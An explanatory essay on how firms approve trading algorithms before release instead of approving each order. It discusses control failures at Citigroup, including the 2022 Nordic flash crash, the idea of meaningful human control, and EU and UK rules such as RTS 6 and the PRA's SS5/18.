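# Approving trading algorithms before release instead of approving each trade

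## Orders, trading algorithms and releases

Algorithmic trading is buying and selling shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments with computer programs that set at least one feature of each order, such as its price, size or timing. It has replaced most trading by hand. People in the US stock market used to trade face to face on an exchange floor or by telephone with a dealer, but electronic systems that match buyers with sellers have taken over most of that work, according to the legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), now describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

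Algorithmic trading changed when people give their approval. A trader on the telephone accepted or rejected each order before it reached the market, which is called order approval. When programs send the orders, someone at the firm authorises a version of the program to run live, and it then trades without anyone approving each order. This is called release approval. Judging whether the firm keeps meaningful control over the orders requires some knowledge of how an order travels and what information people have when they approve a release.

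### The life of an order

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy 60,000 shares of a company that trades at about $25. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the usual route for a large US investor's order. The manager enters the order in an order management system, which tracks positions and cash, and the order goes through compliance checks. The system may combine it with other managers' orders for the same stock. The order then goes to an execution management system, from which the fund's trader can send it to a broker's algorithm. The trader can set limits, such as paying no more than $25.20 a share and accounting for no more than 10% of trading in the stock.

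The order that reaches the broker is the parent order. If sellers saw a bid for 60,000 shares, they would know that a large buyer had arrived, and prices would rise. So the broker's algorithm splits the parent order into child orders of perhaps a few hundred shares each, and sets a time, price, size and venue (the exchange or other market that receives the order) for each one.

The limits partly determine the timing. If the market trades 5,000 shares a minute, a 10% cap allows the program to buy at most 500 a minute, and the purchase takes at least two hours. The program also chooses a price. A patient order, which matches what other buyers are offering, may get the shares cheaply or may never trade, while a bid at the price sellers are asking usually trades quickly but costs more. Price partly determines size, because better-informed traders can exploit a patient order while it waits. In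 Beason and Wahal's data, the median patient limit order was 3% of the quantity displayed at the best price, compared with 13% for limit orders priced to trade at once. The program can send orders to a public exchange or a "dark pool", a private market that does not display its orders.

The program then receives the executions, which traders call fills. It works out how many shares remain to buy, cancels stale child orders and sends new ones. When it has finished, the fund's own system divides the shares among the fund's accounts.

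Beason and Wahal followed four standard algorithms at one large broker from 2012 to 2016. Their data are some years old but unusually complete. The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes. It produced 126 child orders, of which 38 traded. The child orders totaled $918,000, more than three times the size of the parent, because the algorithm kept placing new orders for shares that earlier ones had failed to fill. Only $165,000 of that total traded.

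When brokers worked orders by hand, the fund manager, the fund's trader, the broker's trader and the dealer at the other end of the telephone could each refuse a trade. The fund manager and the fund's trader still can. As clients, they make heavy use of price and volume limits, and they often cancel a parent order before it is complete. But they have no influence over the mechanics of execution, and nobody at the broker approves each slice of the order anymore.

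Some firms trade without customer orders. A market maker, for example, continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, and its programs generate those quotes from market data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard known in the industry as RTS 6, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which carry out a decision already made. When a firm connects the first kind to the second, no person has approved even the parent order.

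### Why one person cannot approve every order

A person could follow one average parent order without much trouble, since 126 child orders in 84 minutes is one every 40 seconds, but many parent orders run at once. The four algorithms in Beason and Wahal's study split 2.3 million parent orders into more than 300 million child orders over five years. US stock exchanges open for 390 minutes on about 252 days a year, or roughly 490,000 minutes over five years, so the algorithms averaged 4.7 new parent orders and about 610 child orders a minute. Since each parent order lasted 84 minutes on average, nearly 400 were in progress at a typical moment.

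If an approver takes five seconds to review each order, they can review 12 a minute, so a firm needs one approver for every 12 orders per minute.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets one of its thresholds for high-frequency trading at an average of four messages a second on a single venue, or 240 a minute. A message is one instruction to buy or sell, or to cancel or modify an order, as PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading* explains.

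| Flow | Per minute | Time one person has for each | Approvers needed at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent orders, Beason and Wahal | 4.7 | 13 seconds | fewer than 1 |
| EU high-frequency threshold, one venue | 240 | 0.25 seconds | 20 |
| Child orders, Beason and Wahal | 610 | 0.1 seconds | 51 |
| A firm sending 3,000 orders a minute | 3,000 | 0.02 seconds | 250 |

These are averages, and orders bunch together when markets move, which is when an approver would most want time to think. Volumes across the whole market are far larger. ICE (2026), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, reported that the exchange's systems processed more than a trillion messages on each of two days in 2025.

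A firm could in principle hire the 51 people, but the delays would still badly damage the trading. Among limit orders that were priced to trade at once and could rest on the book, half of those that filled did so within 0.12 seconds, so an order that had waited five seconds for approval would often arrive after the market had changed. The approvers also could not simply divide the work, because the price of the next child order depends on whether the last ones traded, and the program would have to stop for each approval.

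The first row of the table is the exception. One person could approve every parent order in that sample with time to spare, so human approval remains practical for customer business at the parent-order level.

### When trading counts as algorithmic

At some firms, a program works out the orders and a trader authorises them, singly or in batches, before they go to market. The legal duties to test and authorise programs apply only if this still counts as algorithmic trading.

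MiFID II, the EU directive on markets in financial instruments, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention, as quoted in ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022). These parameters include whether to initiate the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them, process them without setting any parameter, or handle completed trades.

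In a non-binding briefing, ESMA treats a trader's authorisation of every order as no more than "limited" human intervention, because a program still determined part of the order. On its reading, trading falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading only where people set all the parameters themselves. This is a slightly broad use of "limited", since in ordinary English someone who reads each order and can refuse it intervenes a good deal. But the European Commission's regulation, which is binding, supports ESMA's reading. Under the regulation, human intervention counts as limited or absent wherever an automated system makes decisions, according to pre-determined parameters, at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order.

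The border runs through some familiar tools:

- A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside, according to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.
- A firm that merely passes a client's order to another firm, which then uses algorithms, is not itself trading algorithmically under ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016).
- A simple router, which picks the venue and leaves the order otherwise unchanged, falls outside. A smart order router that also sets, say, the size of each piece falls inside.

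A firm cannot avoid release approval by adding a button for a trader to press. It may also use order approval if it has few enough orders.

### What a release contains

Code is part of a release, but it seldom determines by itself what the program will do. The same code behaves differently with different parameters, the numbers and settings that people can change without editing the code. If someone enters 100% where the pension fund's trader meant 10%, the program runs exactly as written and buys as fast as the market allows. The program also depends on data feeds, which supply the prices and volumes it uses to calculate orders, and on connections to venues, each with its own rules for accepting and matching orders. Finally, limits set the largest order, the largest position, and the instruments and venues the program may use.

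All of this has to be installed together on the machines that trade, which firms call production. The European Commission's definition of a production environment includes the software and hardware that traders use, order routing, market data, the databases the system depends on, risk controls and the processing of completed trades. A fault in any of these can cause a sound program to fail, as happened at Knight Capital, the US broker whose losses in 2012 began with new code missing from one server.

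An approver also needs to know what the algorithm is for. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money, found that many kept detailed inventories of their algorithms. A good entry described the algorithm's intended behaviour, named its owner and the people permitted to operate it, and listed the markets where it ran. Some entries included its risk parameters. Others omitted the names of the people who could operate it.

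Several kinds of staff work on a release, though titles vary and in a small firm one person may do more than one job. Developers write the program and run most of the tests. The trader in charge of the program knows what the strategy is supposed to achieve and watches it once it is live. Risk staff estimate how much the firm could lose and help set limits that keep the loss tolerable. Compliance staff look for behaviour that would break a venue's rules or amount to market abuse. Technology staff install the release and keep its feeds and connections working.

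The staff involved have reasons to disagree about order limits, because a tight limit protects the firm but may also stop a profitable strategy from trading. ESMA therefore wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set these limits together, with support from technology staff. How much each group contributes varies by firm. In the FCA's review, compliance staff at some firms questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave on the market, while at others they lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Finally, RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the algorithm's deployment.

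### What stands in for order approval

Release approval is a person's authorisation for one version of a program to trade live. Pre-trade controls automatically block orders that breach set limits before they leave the firm. In live monitoring, people watch the program as it runs and can use a kill switch to stop it and cancel its outstanding orders.

Pre-trade controls take over part of the human approver's job by catching plainly wrong orders in microseconds. A price collar blocks a bid at $250 for a $25 share. Other controls cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages a program may send. A throttle switches off a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times. At many of the firms the FCA reviewed, these controls ran on an internal server, so that orders in breach could not leave the firm's gateway.

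A limit on the size of each order can miss errors when an algorithm splits its orders. Suppose the limit is 1,000 shares an order and the pension fund's algorithm gets stuck in a loop, buying 300 shares at a time. Every child order passes the check, but after a thousand of them the fund owns 300,000 shares instead of the 60,000 it wanted. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total of the child orders. The running total has to leave out cancelled orders. Counting them would also stop algorithms that are working properly, since the average parent order in Beason and Wahal's sample generated child orders worth three times its own value.

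ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader must not be able to override a hard block on their own, or avoid it by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block has a lower threshold and works as a warning. The trader may dismiss it, preferably only by taking a deliberate step such as re-entering the order's details.

Monitoring deals with behaviour that no single order reveals. The European Commission's standard requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to watch trading as it happens, with alerts appearing within five seconds of an event. At 3,000 orders a minute, an algorithm can send 250 orders in that time, before anyone begins to react. The kill switch cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it cannot reverse completed trades, so the firm must decide what to do with the shares it has bought. The firm can use the switch selectively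 only if it can tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order.

Firms still approve individual orders in one case. When a pre-trade control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, RTS 6 allows the firm to override the block for that specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it.

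## What approving a program does and does not promise about its trades

Suppose an office manager tells an assistant to pay any supplier's invoice under $500 that matches a purchase order. The manager has approved a rule, so the assistant can now pay hundreds of invoices that the manager never sees. Then a $480 invoice comes in for chairs that arrived broken. The rule covers it, but the manager would have refused to pay, so a good assistant asks first.

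Someone who approves a rule has to imagine in advance the cases it will cover, while someone who approves each application can look at the actual case, such as an invoice and the chairs it bills for. The rule will also settle cases that nobody imagined. But the person approving it can think for as long as they like and only has to approve it once.

Release approval is a standing instruction of this kind, but a program cannot fill the gaps as an assistant can. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that delegating to people relies on shared understanding. Employees learn an organisation's purposes through training and experience, and a manager can check their understanding by talking to them. AI agents have no such background, so people must write down the purposes and limits beforehand. This is even more true of a simple trading algorithm.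 If the pension fund's trader would want to stop buying on a rumour of fraud, someone must either write a rule for that in advance or watch the program while it trades.

A sound approval also does not guarantee good trades. The fund's algorithm may buy at $25.10 a minute before bad news takes the price to $22. Nobody would have approved that order with hindsight, but it fits what people did approve, which was steady buying up to a price limit with no attempt to predict news. A firm can still reasonably ask that its orders be of a kind that informed people considered and accepted.

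### Five conditions

For the approval of a program to carry over to its orders, five things have to be true:

1. Changes come back for approval.
2. Testing would expose the behaviour that matters.
3. Reviewers understand the program and can refuse it.
4. The program that runs is the one that reviewers approved.
5. The live market resembles the one in the tests.

If reviewers understand a program and are free to refuse it, their approval is an informed decision about the behaviour they saw in testing. If the tests covered what matters and the market still resembles the test market, the program will behave the same way when it trades. If the firm installed the right program and sends every change back to the reviewers, their decision still applies to the program trading today. If any of these conditions fails, the program may send orders that nobody has accepted.

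One firm provides an example of each failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and the largest investment firms, fined the London broker of the US bank Citigroup for weak trading controls between 2018 and 2022. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that traders there changed the size limit in a program that quotes prices to clients about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the internal approval that the firm's policy required. The traders did not know they needed approval. Unapproved changes can also be too small for anyone to notice, and ESMA warns that minor recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

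Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, so its tests could miss a fault in the handover between two systems. Risk staff were supposed to question the reasons for each limit, a simple form of what regulators call effective challenge, but an outside review in 2022 sometimes found no evidence that they had.

In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated another one. Because of a bug, this also disabled the control that blocks repeated orders. Four months later, a client's order set off about 600 child orders a second, and the firm generated 1,066,493 of them before support staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's own monitors missed it because the control that should have alerted them was off.

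The last failure involved a control that paused an order when the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again for more than two years.

Regulators wrote this history because the firm's controls were poor, so it does not show how often the conditions fail at other firms. But most of the failures were ordinary office events, such as a setting that nobody rechecked.

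### What "meaningful control" could mean

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners use it to demand that people, not computers, remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe two positions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Roorda holds that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy a weapon. Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. In trading, where the stakes are usually lower, Roorda's view corresponds to release approval and Asaro's to order approval.

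Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough, because an operator may be able to influence only the least important parts of a process, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

They call one condition tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if either had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. Their example is a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow, so it gave the right answers without tracking wolves. A trading algorithm could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a firm wants one that slows down when few others are trading, and all the quiet periods in its test data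 fell around noon. An algorithm that slowed down at noon would pass the tests but then trade at full speed on a quiet morning.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, someone who approves a trading program is absent when it sends an order, but is responsible for the order because they approved the program.

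The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is up to the commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A developer and a head trader could rely on each other in the same way.

On this account, Roorda is right that people can exercise control in advance and at a distance, but wrong to assume that following the existing procedure secures it. Approving a trading program before release can likewise give a firm control over its trades, but following the approval procedure doesn't guarantee it. Good tests and a familiar market give a trading firm reason to believe that its program tracks the right things. Tracing needs a reviewer who understands the program, and it lapses if someone later alters or replaces the program, because the reviewer understood a different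 one.

Both conditions have drawn objections. The definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count or how responsive a system must be. A program built to manipulate prices might track its owner's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, objects more generally that what counts as "meaningful" is subjective and ambiguous. Baum and colleagues also distinguish between near and distant reasons, following earlier work on self-driving cars. A car can brake and merge faultlessly and still fail to serve the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an algorithm can respond to every change in price while buying shares that the client no longer needs.

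Tracing can also become a formality, because a firm can always find someone to sign. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, describes organisations that assign responsibility for a failure to the nearest person, even if that person had no authority, information, tools or time to stop it. This objection seems to apply to superficial versions of release approval rather than to tracing itself, which requires real understanding.

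### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think nobody can meet the tracing condition for certain machines. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control. Someone who operates a machine according to its manual can predict what it will do, and so is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead. But a machine that learns while in use changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is costly. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that neither is responsible.

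Matthias thinks a conventional trading algorithm leaves no gap in responsibility, because its programmers wrote every line and can always find and fix their errors. Citigroup's disabled control shows that he is optimistic about finding errors, but it is still reasonable to hold the programmers responsible, since a person could have found that bug before a client's order triggered it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a program changes itself after approval.

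*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* rejects the argument because autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supports the first claim. People who toss a coin to settle an important matter know that the result is random, and cannot blame the coin. A firm that releases a program it cannot predict has made a similar choice. Baum and colleagues reach a related conclusion by distinguishing blame from answerability. Whoever set the program's limits owes others an explanation of what it did, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

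Matthias observes that societies already share the cost of some accidents through insurance and taxes. Sharing the cost is easier to accept for trading losses than for deaths. But compensation comes after the harm and gives nobody control over the program's next order.

### The Citigroup basket trade of 2 May 2022

A person who approves each order sees the actual order and price, and can catch mistakes that no review of the program would reveal, such as an absurd instruction given to a sound algorithm. One such instruction caused the Nordic flash crash.

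The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an order-entry error at Citigroup in London. On a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. One of the tools for building such baskets was down, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system and put 58 million in the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

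The trader checked the total but looked at the one field that was wrong. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of -1, and the field showed -58,000,000. Other fields showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed the largest orders. A last box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", correctly gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

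| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the basket 14 minutes later. The staff who normally monitored these orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team missed most of the alerts it should have seen because its software had filtered them out. The trader found the error alone, after noticing a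 large and growing short position on a risk screen.

Share indices in Denmark, Finland and Sweden fell by about 6.5%, 7% and 8% and recovered within roughly seven minutes, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024). Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the temporary loss across Europe at €300 billion and quoted an investment director who blamed the other algorithms and automatic sell orders that the mistake triggered. Nasdaq Stockholm's disciplinary committee mainly blamed the trader's actions and Citigroup's controls. Both explanations can be true, because $1.4 billion of selling could hardly have moved prices so far if others had not sold or stopped buying, especially with London closed for the holiday.

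Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined its London broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Nasdaq Stockholm fined a sister company 6 million Swedish kronor.

This is a bad result for order approval. The trader had only one basket to review, and the final box showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader still gave both approvals, and it was automatic controls that stopped $418 billion of the $444 billion.

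Citigroup also handled order approval badly. The same person entered the basket and approved it, and the FCA criticised a pop-up that mixed trivial warnings with serious ones and let traders dismiss them unread. A colleague who saw only the $196 billion figure would very probably have refused to approve the trade. The people who set the limits had failed too. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London, where it would have stopped the trade entirely.

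Within two weeks Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion in London and tightened several other limits. A $3 billion basket, about fifty times what the trader meant to sell, would still be under that limit. A second person's approval could help prevent errors of that size.

### Approving the same warning again and again

An earlier incident on the same desk makes the trader's click easier to understand. In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up warning that some orders carried a client's price limit. The warning was accurate, because a software release meant for client orders had also applied price limits to the firm's own baskets, and nobody had told the desk. According to the PRA, the trader explained that traders "frequently received the pop-up" because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal reviews that year found that managers of Citigroup's share-trading desks did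 not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, so they could not tell careful overrides from habitual ones.

Traders' habit of dismissing pop-up warnings is unsurprising given research on human attention. Baum and colleagues, drawing on studies of people who supervise automated systems, describe monitoring as the hardest part of the job to sustain because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. Devitt cites findings that boredom leads to mind wandering and reduced effort. This research concerns supervision and dull tasks in general, not traders' pop-ups, but the incentives on a trading desk also encourage inattention. If one warning in a thousand marks a real error and a trader sees a hundred a day, the trader will be right to dismiss every warning for about ten days between real errors.

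Habit also weakens the main statistical argument for checking every order. Suppose an approver catches nine bad orders in ten. If a faulty program sends three in a row, the chance of missing all three is only one in a thousand, provided that the checks are independent. But someone who has learned to dismiss a certain warning will probably dismiss it all three times, and one click can dismiss many warnings at once, as when the Citigroup trader dismissed 646.

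### The case for one careful review

The best argument for approving algorithms before release is that people have time to think carefully then. Devitt makes this argument for weapons by analogy with advance care directives, in which patients decide what treatment they want before they become too ill to choose. Training can speed up a soldier's reflexes but not careful deliberation. Devitt therefore proposes that people deliberate beforehand, using simulations that slow a fast system down until they can follow each decision.

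Approving algorithms instead of individual orders saves a lot of review time. The four algorithms in Beason and Wahal's study sent about 238,000 child orders in a trading day, and approving them at five seconds each would take about 330 hours of work every day. If a firm instead spent those 330 hours once, on reviewing the four programs, each program would get about two weeks of one person's full-time work.

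Reviewers with two weeks can also ask questions that staff have no time to ask during trading. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase but did not know about the matching sale, and they sent an order for 2 million shares with no price limit just before the closing auction ended. The price jumped, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Staff could see the actual order, but they had no time to find out what it was for. A reviewer weeks earlier could have asked what the system would do if an exchange rejected one half of a pair.

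If a reviewer finds a fault in a program before release, fixing it keeps it out of every later order, whereas someone approving individual orders has to catch it each time. But a fault the reviewer misses can affect many orders. An order approver who overlooks a bad order lets through only that one, but when Citigroup's staff missed a bug in their January 2021 change, it produced 600 orders a second until someone stopped the orders.

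## Who signs off a trading algorithm, and what the rules require

In the EU and the UK, firms approve the trading algorithms they want to use, and no regulator examines the programs first. The law sets out how firms must organise this approval, mainly in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the second chapter of RTS 6. The UK kept this chapter after leaving the EU, and the current British text is the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017). An October 2025 revision to its article on annual reviews mostly replaced references to EU law with references to UK law and did not change firms' duties.

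### Methods, tests and a signature

Suppose the pension fund's broker writes a new execution algorithm. Under Article 5, the broker needs a clear method for developing and testing such programs before it releases one. The method has to cover design, performance, record-keeping and approval, and it must allocate responsibilities and resources. It also has to ensure that the algorithm:

- does not behave in ways the firm did not intend;
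- complies with the firm's other duties under RTS 6;
- complies with the rules and systems of the venues it uses;
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and has an off switch for when those conditions require one.

"Ensure" sets a demanding standard, because no set of tests can rule out every unintended behaviour, and testers can recognise behaviour as unintended only if someone has written down what the firm intended. Disorderly trading is also hard to define. When ESMA consulted the industry on these rules, most participants did not want it to define the term, because markets and trading styles differ so much. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an academic study based on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, describes that consultation.

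A person designated by senior management must authorise the algorithm before the broker deploys it, and again before any substantial update. Article 5 does not specify this person's rank or bar someone from the desk that will profit from the algorithm. Another part of RTS 6 requires the firm to employ staff with enough technical knowledge of its algorithms, but does not specifically require the person who signs to have that knowledge.

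The firm must also record every material change to its trading software, including what changed and when, who changed it and who approved it. After a bad trade, the firm can therefore identify who made or approved a change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also requires that person to have understood the program.

The authorisation, the four aims and the duty to adapt tests to each market apply only to algorithms "leading to order execution", but every trading algorithm needs a development method and a record of material changes. The regulation's preamble explains that this limit exempts pure investment decision algorithms whose orders people execute by non-automated means. A model that recommends buying 60,000 shares therefore needs no authorisation if a trader buys them by telephone, but it does if the firm connects it to an execution algorithm.

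That is reasonable for market accidents, since a trader on the telephone cannot send 600 orders a second. It is less reassuring for bad investment decisions, which a trader may carry out without question. Some firms go further than they have to. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) lists as good practice putting investment algorithms through the same controls even where they may fall outside the legal definition of algorithmic trading.

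Article 7 requires firms to test in an environment separate from production, so that a faulty program cannot send real orders during testing. A firm may build this environment itself or use one provided by an exchange or software vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the tests. The requirement covers all of the aims except compliance with venues' rules and systems. Article 6 covers that aim with a separate conformance test, which checks how the program communicates with the venue.

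A separate test environment can differ from production in important ways. Participants in ESMA's consultation wanted more interaction between the two environments, and more consistency among the test environments that exchanges offer. RTS 6 does not specify how closely a test environment must resemble the live one.

The broker must also set limits on what the algorithm may trade, at what prices and in what quantities. The algorithm can start trading once these limits are set and the authorisation is signed.

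### The annual review

Article 9 requires the firm to review its algorithms and the process by which it approved them every year, in what it calls a self-assessment and validation. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technically knowledgeable staff, and tells compliance about any deficiencies. Internal audit, if the firm has one, then checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies the report identifies.

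This sensibly spreads the work across people with different interests, but they all work for the firm, and no outsider has to check the report. A small firm may have no internal auditors either.

The review includes a stress test of the firm's systems. Article 10 requires the firm to run its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months. It must do the same with its highest trading volume. The article does not specify whether to measure the peak over a second, a minute or a day. The choice matters because a system that copes with twice the load of its busiest day may still fail under twice the load of its busiest second.

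A quiet half-year also makes the test easier. If a firm's traffic peaked at 10,000 messages a second, it must test at 20,000. A panic that tripled the peak would push its systems well beyond the load it had tested, and systems are most likely to be overloaded after a calm period ends suddenly. According to the interview study, many firms told ESMA that these stress tests produced artificial results. ESMA accepts that doubling the volume of trading is hard to simulate, because it involves every step from generating an order to processing the completed trade. It asks only for "a reasonable level of assurance".

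The test covers the firm's kill switch, pre-trade controls and monitoring as well as its algorithms. In principle, it could have exposed the disabled control at Citigroup if testers had sent a flood of repeated orders through that control. But the fault existed for only about four months before a client's order triggered it. An annual test on a random date would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of falling within those months.

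### What ESMA wants from a self-assessment

Regulators depend heavily on these reports. A draft of the standard, *RTS 6* (2015), described the self-assessment as one of the cornerstones of supervision. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, checked compliance in its 2020 review of algorithmic trading by analysing firms' self-assessments, and then studied several firms and trading venues in depth.

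Many participants in ESMA's consultation said that firms had too little guidance on the reports, and that the reports varied so much that regulators could do little with them. They still opposed a standard template because they expected firms to fill it in without thinking.

In its supervisory briefing of February 2026, ESMA advises firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each relevant one, and give a clear rationale for their overall conclusion. It doesn't provide a form for this. A firm that considers one of the required pre-trade controls irrelevant to its business should justify leaving it out. An annex to RTS 6 also lists factors such as the scale and complexity of a firm's business. ESMA clarifies that firms should take these factors into account, but that they are not standards to meet.

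The advice to report article by article should make omissions easier to spot, but this format is less suited to finding faults that run across several systems, such as an order that passes each check but goes wrong between them. A firm could truthfully write "compliant" beside every article and still have such a fault.

ESMA (2026) wrote the briefing mainly for national regulators, whose practices had diverged, as a tool for their day-to-day supervision. It is not law, and regulators do not have to follow it or explain why they have not. It draws on a joint exercise in which ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls after the Nordic flash crash. ESMA dates the exercise to 2024, but the law firm CMS, in its note on the briefing, dates it to 2022, the year of the crash. ESMA and the regulators found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that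 how they ran them often differed and was not always robust.

The briefing is firmer about bought-in algorithms. A firm that uses another company's program remains solely responsible for complying with RTS 6 and should be able to suspend the program without asking the supplier. It also needs enough access to the supplier's tests and records to understand what it is approving. This may be difficult for small brokers, which often buy technology because they cannot afford to develop it.

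### Several signatures at the largest firms

RTS 6 requires authorisation by one designated person. In supervisory statement SS5/18, the PRA (2018) expects more of the firms it supervises. The statement also covers trading that RTS 6 does not, such as spot foreign exchange (the immediate exchange of one currency for another).

Before a firm approves an algorithm, the PRA expects it to have named owners, who are accountable for its use and performance, and to have passed its tests. Every relevant function, including the trading desk and an independent risk function, must also have signed off on the risks that concern it, in both normal and "severe but plausible" conditions. For the broker's new algorithm, risk staff might ask how large a position it could build up if its price feed froze, while operations staff might ask whether they could process all the resulting trades.

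The PRA also expects the approval to specify which controls must be in place before anyone uses the algorithm. At a minimum, these controls limit the size and frequency of its orders, its message rate, its position and the firm's exposure to each counterparty. They also deal with out-of-date market data and let the firm trace each order to its source.

People who did not write the code should test it and document any material differences between the test environment and production. This partly fills the gap in Article 7. The firm does not have to make the two environments identical, but the people who sign off the algorithm can see what the tests left out.

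An approval covers a defined use. The firm's inventory should list the regions, instruments and desks each algorithm is approved for, and any restrictions. If an algorithm works well in Paris and the broker adapts it for Frankfurt, the PRA treats the Frankfurt version as a new algorithm that needs its own tests and approval. Firms also should not split a significant change into smaller ones to get a lighter review.

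A second inventory should list the risk controls, showing each control's current setting, who may change it, and which other values they may choose without authorisation. The Citigroup traders who kept changing a size limit without approval needed such a record. Publishing these expectations was evidently not enough to make Citigroup meet them, because the PRA found the bank's controls inadequate over a period that fell almost entirely after its statement took effect in June 2018.

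The statement also requires the firm to identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading in that person's formal statement of responsibilities. The board or its risk committee approves the overall framework. The senior manager does not have to sign each release. In practice, more junior staff approve the algorithms, and they are more likely to understand them.

### What the FCA found in 2025

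The FCA's August 2025 review shows how some firms carry out these duties. It covered ten principal trading firms of various sizes, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

Most firms had formal procedures that made clear who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying an algorithm. Often, several parts of the business had to approve a release. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Many developed their algorithms globally but still required local approval in the UK. Many also gave an established algorithm the same scrutiny as a new one when they took it into a new market. Some hired external auditors to review their self-assessments, which often produced a list of improvements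 that the firm then tracked.

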